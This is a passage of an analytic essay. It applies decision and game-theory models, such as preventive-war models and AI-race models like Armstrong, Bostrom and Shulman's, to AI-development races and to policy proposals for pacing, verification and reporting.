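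Now suppose the neighbor can demand inspections instead. Inspections would cause a loss of 4 units, so *A* is 4, and would prevent half the harm from a program. If there is a program, they reduce the loss from 80 to 44, so *M* is 36. The neighbor should demand inspections if the probability of a program is above 4/40, or 10 percent. Analysts don't need to settle whether the probability is 30 or 60 percent first, because the neighbor should demand inspections and stay out of a war in either case.

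The rule compares one response with doing nothing, which can be a serious mistake when there are several responses. This is the expected loss from each in the same example:

| Probability of a program | Do nothing | Inspections | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 8 | 8 | 60 |
| 40 percent | 32 | 20 | 60 |
| 80 percent | 64 | 36 | 60 |
| 100 percent | 80 | 44 | 60 |

At a probability of 80 percent, war is better than doing nothing, so a government that considered only those two options would invade. But inspections are better than war at every probability, even 100 percent. The choice in March 2003 was similar, since inspectors were already working in Iraq. The numbers in this example are invented, and someone who thought inspections would prevent almost no harm would get a different answer. A government can accept or reject that view of inspections whatever it believes about the program.

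The rule also treats the probability as fixed, which works for rain because carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather. But a rival can respond to threats by giving up its program, hurrying to finish it or hiding it better, as Iraq did after Israel bombed Osirak.

### How a hidden program can lead to a mistaken war

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies this problem with a model of two states. One can invest in weapons that would quickly shift the balance of power, and the other can attack first to prevent this. If the second state can see every investment, there is no war, because the first state knows it would be attacked if it started a program and so doesn't start one.

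If a state can miss a rival's investment in a weapon, the rival may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the weapon when it is too late to attack. The state knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence. Some of these attacks will hit rivals that had no program.

In a simplified version of the argument, the decision rule gives a rough idea of how many. If Ruritania's neighbor never attacked without evidence, Ruritania would build in secret, which would give the neighbor good reason to attack even when it saw nothing. But if the neighbor always attacked, Ruritania would gain nothing by building, so it wouldn't build, and every attack would be a mistake. In the stable outcome, the neighbor sometimes attacks when it sees nothing, and Ruritania builds just often enough that the chance of a hidden program in those cases equals *A*/(*A* + *M*).

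If the war costs 60, that chance is 75 percent, so one in four attacks made without evidence would be a mistake. If better weapons cut the cost to 20, the threshold would fall to 20/80, or 25 percent, and three in four would be mistakes. A country that loses little by destroying a suspected program has less reason to make sure the program exists. Debs and Monteiro reach the same general conclusion, that effective preventive wars are more likely to target countries that have no such program.

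They apply the model to Iraq in 2003. It explains why a rational government might attack on weak evidence. It fits less well with the last weeks before the invasion, when inspectors were supplying new evidence and the administration didn't wait for more. The model also assumes that states know how much power would shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops this assumption and has states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Wars still happen, but less often than in models where everyone knows about the shift in advance. Uncertainty about how much a rival's program would matter therefore makes war less likely, even though uncertainty about whether the program exists can make it more likely.

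### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of AI development in which better estimates of a rival often fail to make everyone safer.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a competitor wins safely, where *e* is enmity, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a competitor's safe win as bad as a disaster.

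A high *µ* means that ability usually decides the race, because teams can gain at most one point by giving up safety. At a low *µ*, cutting corners is a good way to win. Armstrong and colleagues worked out what the teams would do in three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everything. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

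| Enmity | Maximum capability (*µ*) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When they know everyone's, the danger comes from close races. A leader ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the level of enmity. If it chose more safety, the second team could profitably cut its own and overtake it. With an enmity of 1, the leader accepts a 20 percent risk of disaster if its lead is 0.8 and an 80 percent risk if its lead is 0.2. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the most risk, so a very risky team usually wins only if all the teams are weak.

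The model assumes that the teams' information is correct, but it also suggests what a wrong estimate would do. A leader that is ahead by 0.8 but thinks it is ahead by only 0.2 would cut its safety as if the race were close, needlessly quadrupling the risk. Overestimating a rival doesn't always have this effect, because a team that wrongly believes it is hopelessly behind has less reason to take risks.

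Emery-Xu and colleagues changed an important assumption. In the earlier model, the team with the highest score always wins. They added luck, using a formula in which *m* measures how decisive a lead is:

chance that *i* wins = *e*^(*mkᵢ*) / (*e*^(*mkᵢ*) + *e*^(*mkⱼ*))

Here *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, and *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. With a lead of half a point, a state wins about 62 percent of the time if *m* is 1, and about 95 percent of the time if *m* is 6. When *m* is low, luck matters a lot and cutting safety does little to raise a state's chance of winning, so even states in a close race are careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when races are very decisive, which in the case they plotted meant an *m* above about 6. It was still at least as safe for states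 not to know even their own capability as for each to know only its own.

Their historical examples are less convincing than the mathematics. They use the missile gap to show that a state that thinks it is far behind takes more risks, but the United States mainly responded by building more missiles, and it isn't clear how much safety it gave up to do so. A better example is South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off an arms race, because its rivals did not know how far its program had advanced.

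It is uncertain how decisive a lead in AI would be. A company that expects its AI to start improving itself soon may believe that a few months' lead will decide everything, and in these models, that is when a close race is most dangerous.

### Whether rivals can agree to slow down

In these two models, each side chooses its safety level once. Real companies can watch each other and respond, which gives information another use. A company may agree to slow down if it can check that its competitor has slowed down too.

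In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. When the leading AI gets ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*. Suppose the risk of disaster is constant once AI is ahead of safety. If that risk is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain an agreement to move only as fast as safety does. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, they can sustain the agreement even if they hide their newest models.

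Suppose the safe pace *g* is half of top speed, a firm's progress raises its profits by 40 percent a year, and its rival's progress lowers them by 30 percent. The thresholds are then about 5 and 20 percent a year. Between these thresholds, cooperation depends on how long a firm can hide a new model. A firm that cheats undetected for a time *L* gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), so a six-month delay in detection gives it a lead of three months of full-speed work. Cheating is profitable if the delay is long enough. Outside evaluators who report on internal models shorten the delay, so they can sustain an agreement that would otherwise collapse.

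*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same economists, reaches a less comfortable result using a model in which stopping is permanent and each firm fears that its competitor may be the kind that never stops. When trust is very low, both firms race until disaster. At intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster. Making a stop somewhat easier to detect can then do harm, because each firm prefers to wait until it sees the other stop first. Stopping early works again only when detection becomes fast enough.

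Armstrong's warning about information and Fudenberg and Koh's case for it are compatible. A company that learns its competitor is just behind may cut its safety work, but one that learns its competitor is keeping an agreement can keep it too with less risk of falling behind. Publishing a ranking of secret models could therefore be dangerous if nobody has agreed to slow down, but the same measurements could help enforce an agreement. All these models leave out companies' disagreement about how likely a disaster is, which matters a great deal in practice.

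### Guessing wrong about an AI speedup

If outsiders guess too low, rules and safeguards arrive late. Suppose lawmakers need 18 months to pass a law, and a company is working at twice its old pace. In that time, the company makes what used to be 36 months' worth of progress. Lawmakers who thought the speedup was 1.3 would prepare for about 23 months' worth, so they would write the law for models about a year less advanced than the ones it governs. The gap grows with time, so revising estimates often limits the harm.

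Discovering a program late can also lead people to guess too high afterward, and the surprises of 1949 and 1991 contributed to errors of this kind. If a company revealed that its AI had been doing most of its research for a year, people who had dismissed earlier warnings might believe almost any claim about the next company.

Guessing too high does harm mainly by making people race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a country that races changes what its rival thinks it has to gain, and may persuade the rival that mutual restraint is impossible, making the race a self-fulfilling prophecy. Racing also encourages secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, and secrecy makes later estimates worse. The same paper warns that officials who can't accept falling behind might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control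 of AI.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played repeated rounds of a race in which they could develop a technology safely, or faster and less safely. Those who fell behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Someone who wrongly believes that a competitor is ahead would feel the same pressure, although a player in a laboratory game risks much less than a company or a country.

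The most extreme response to a high guess is sabotage. In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, starting with spying and cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centers. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and thought the threat could deter everyone from trying.

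A country that sabotages a data center to stop a research speedup would be acting on a very uncertain estimate, unlike a country that retaliates against a nuclear attack, which is responding to something it can see. Debs and Monteiro's argument implies that if sabotage is easy to carry out and deny, governments will be tempted to use it on weak evidence, and some of the targets will have no dangerous project. "Superintelligence Strategy" partly recognizes this problem and recommends more transparency about data centers and clearer steps of escalation. But an inspector can count the chips in a data center without learning how much of the research the AI is doing.

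Whether an estimate is useful or dangerous depends on who reads it. A regulator who believes an exaggerated speedup may ask a company for unnecessary reports. A competitor who believes it may cut a month of safety testing, and a hostile government may plan an attack.

### Responses that cost little either way

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers included senior executives. The number of signatures later passed 1,300.

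The signers were asking for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown. They wrote that it was hard to predict how much automated research would accelerate progress, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks that asking only for the ability let people sign even if they disagreed about how urgent the danger was. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it. An early count found signatures from about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's, so the statement represents the views of many senior people but not necessarily those of the typical employee.

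Under the decision rule, this kind of request makes sense despite the uncertainty. Suppose preparing takes 1 unit of resources and would save 40 if AI progress became dangerously fast. Then *A* is 1 and *M* is 39, and preparing is worthwhile if the chance of such fast progress is above 2.5 percent. Someone who thinks a speedup of 3 is unlikely can still support the request. An immediate halt would cause a large loss if the alarm were false, so it would need much stronger evidence.

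Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) tried to turn the request into policy in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They found some evidence that companies were getting closer to automating their research, but thought the case for serious danger, and for pacing as the answer, rested more on qualitative arguments. They proposed 23 measures intended to be useful even if the danger proved small and to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage.

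Required reporting is among the best of these measures. Fist and colleagues want Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research and to report incidents, with protection for whistleblowers. Companies lose some staff time if automation speeds up research only a little, but if the speedup is large, the government finds out sooner and has more time to act. The models above suggest giving detailed comparisons of unreleased AI models to evaluators or officials who can keep them confidential, because publishing them could show competitors how close the race is.

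Other measures would add people who understand AI to the government, partly by giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, and would fund technology to verify what a data center is doing. Verification could let rivals check an agreement instead of guessing, but knowing what a data center is doing might also help someone choose a target for sabotage. Some of the 23 measures are also riskier than "low-regret" implies. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment may preserve an American lead, but China could see them as part of a race, particularly if it already overestimates American progress.

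Fist and colleagues suggest making any slowdown conditional. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated research were too risky and at what level. A company that crossed the line would face incentives to move computers and staff from that research to safety work or to serving customers. This avoids an unnecessary slowdown, but somebody still has to judge whether the company has crossed the line. If everything depends on one threshold, such as a speedup of 2, a small error, such as measuring 1.9 as 2.1, changes the whole response. Such an error would matter less if the response came in several smaller steps, with more frequent reports at 1.5 and outside approval for the riskiest work at 2.

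People have objected to pacing from both sides. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the July statement understated the danger. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the largest companies from competition. This would be a real harm of overestimating the speedup, as would delays to new medicines and other benefits. The critics' objection is stronger against a permanent licensing system than against building tools the government might never use.

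Some people now want more than preparation. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, September 2026) described AI leaders who wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. The same month, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately. A voluntary agreement would be quicker than a treaty, but it would not bind companies in China, and one OpenAI employee who signed the July statement pointed out that coordination between competitors raises antitrust problems.

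Preparing costs little only if it begins early enough. Fist and colleagues report that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028, while METR, using a simple forecast, projects that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. Verification tools ready in 2030 would be in time if METR is right, but two years late if the company leaders are. If governments build the tools by 2028 and the leaders prove too optimistic, they will have spent the money a few years early.
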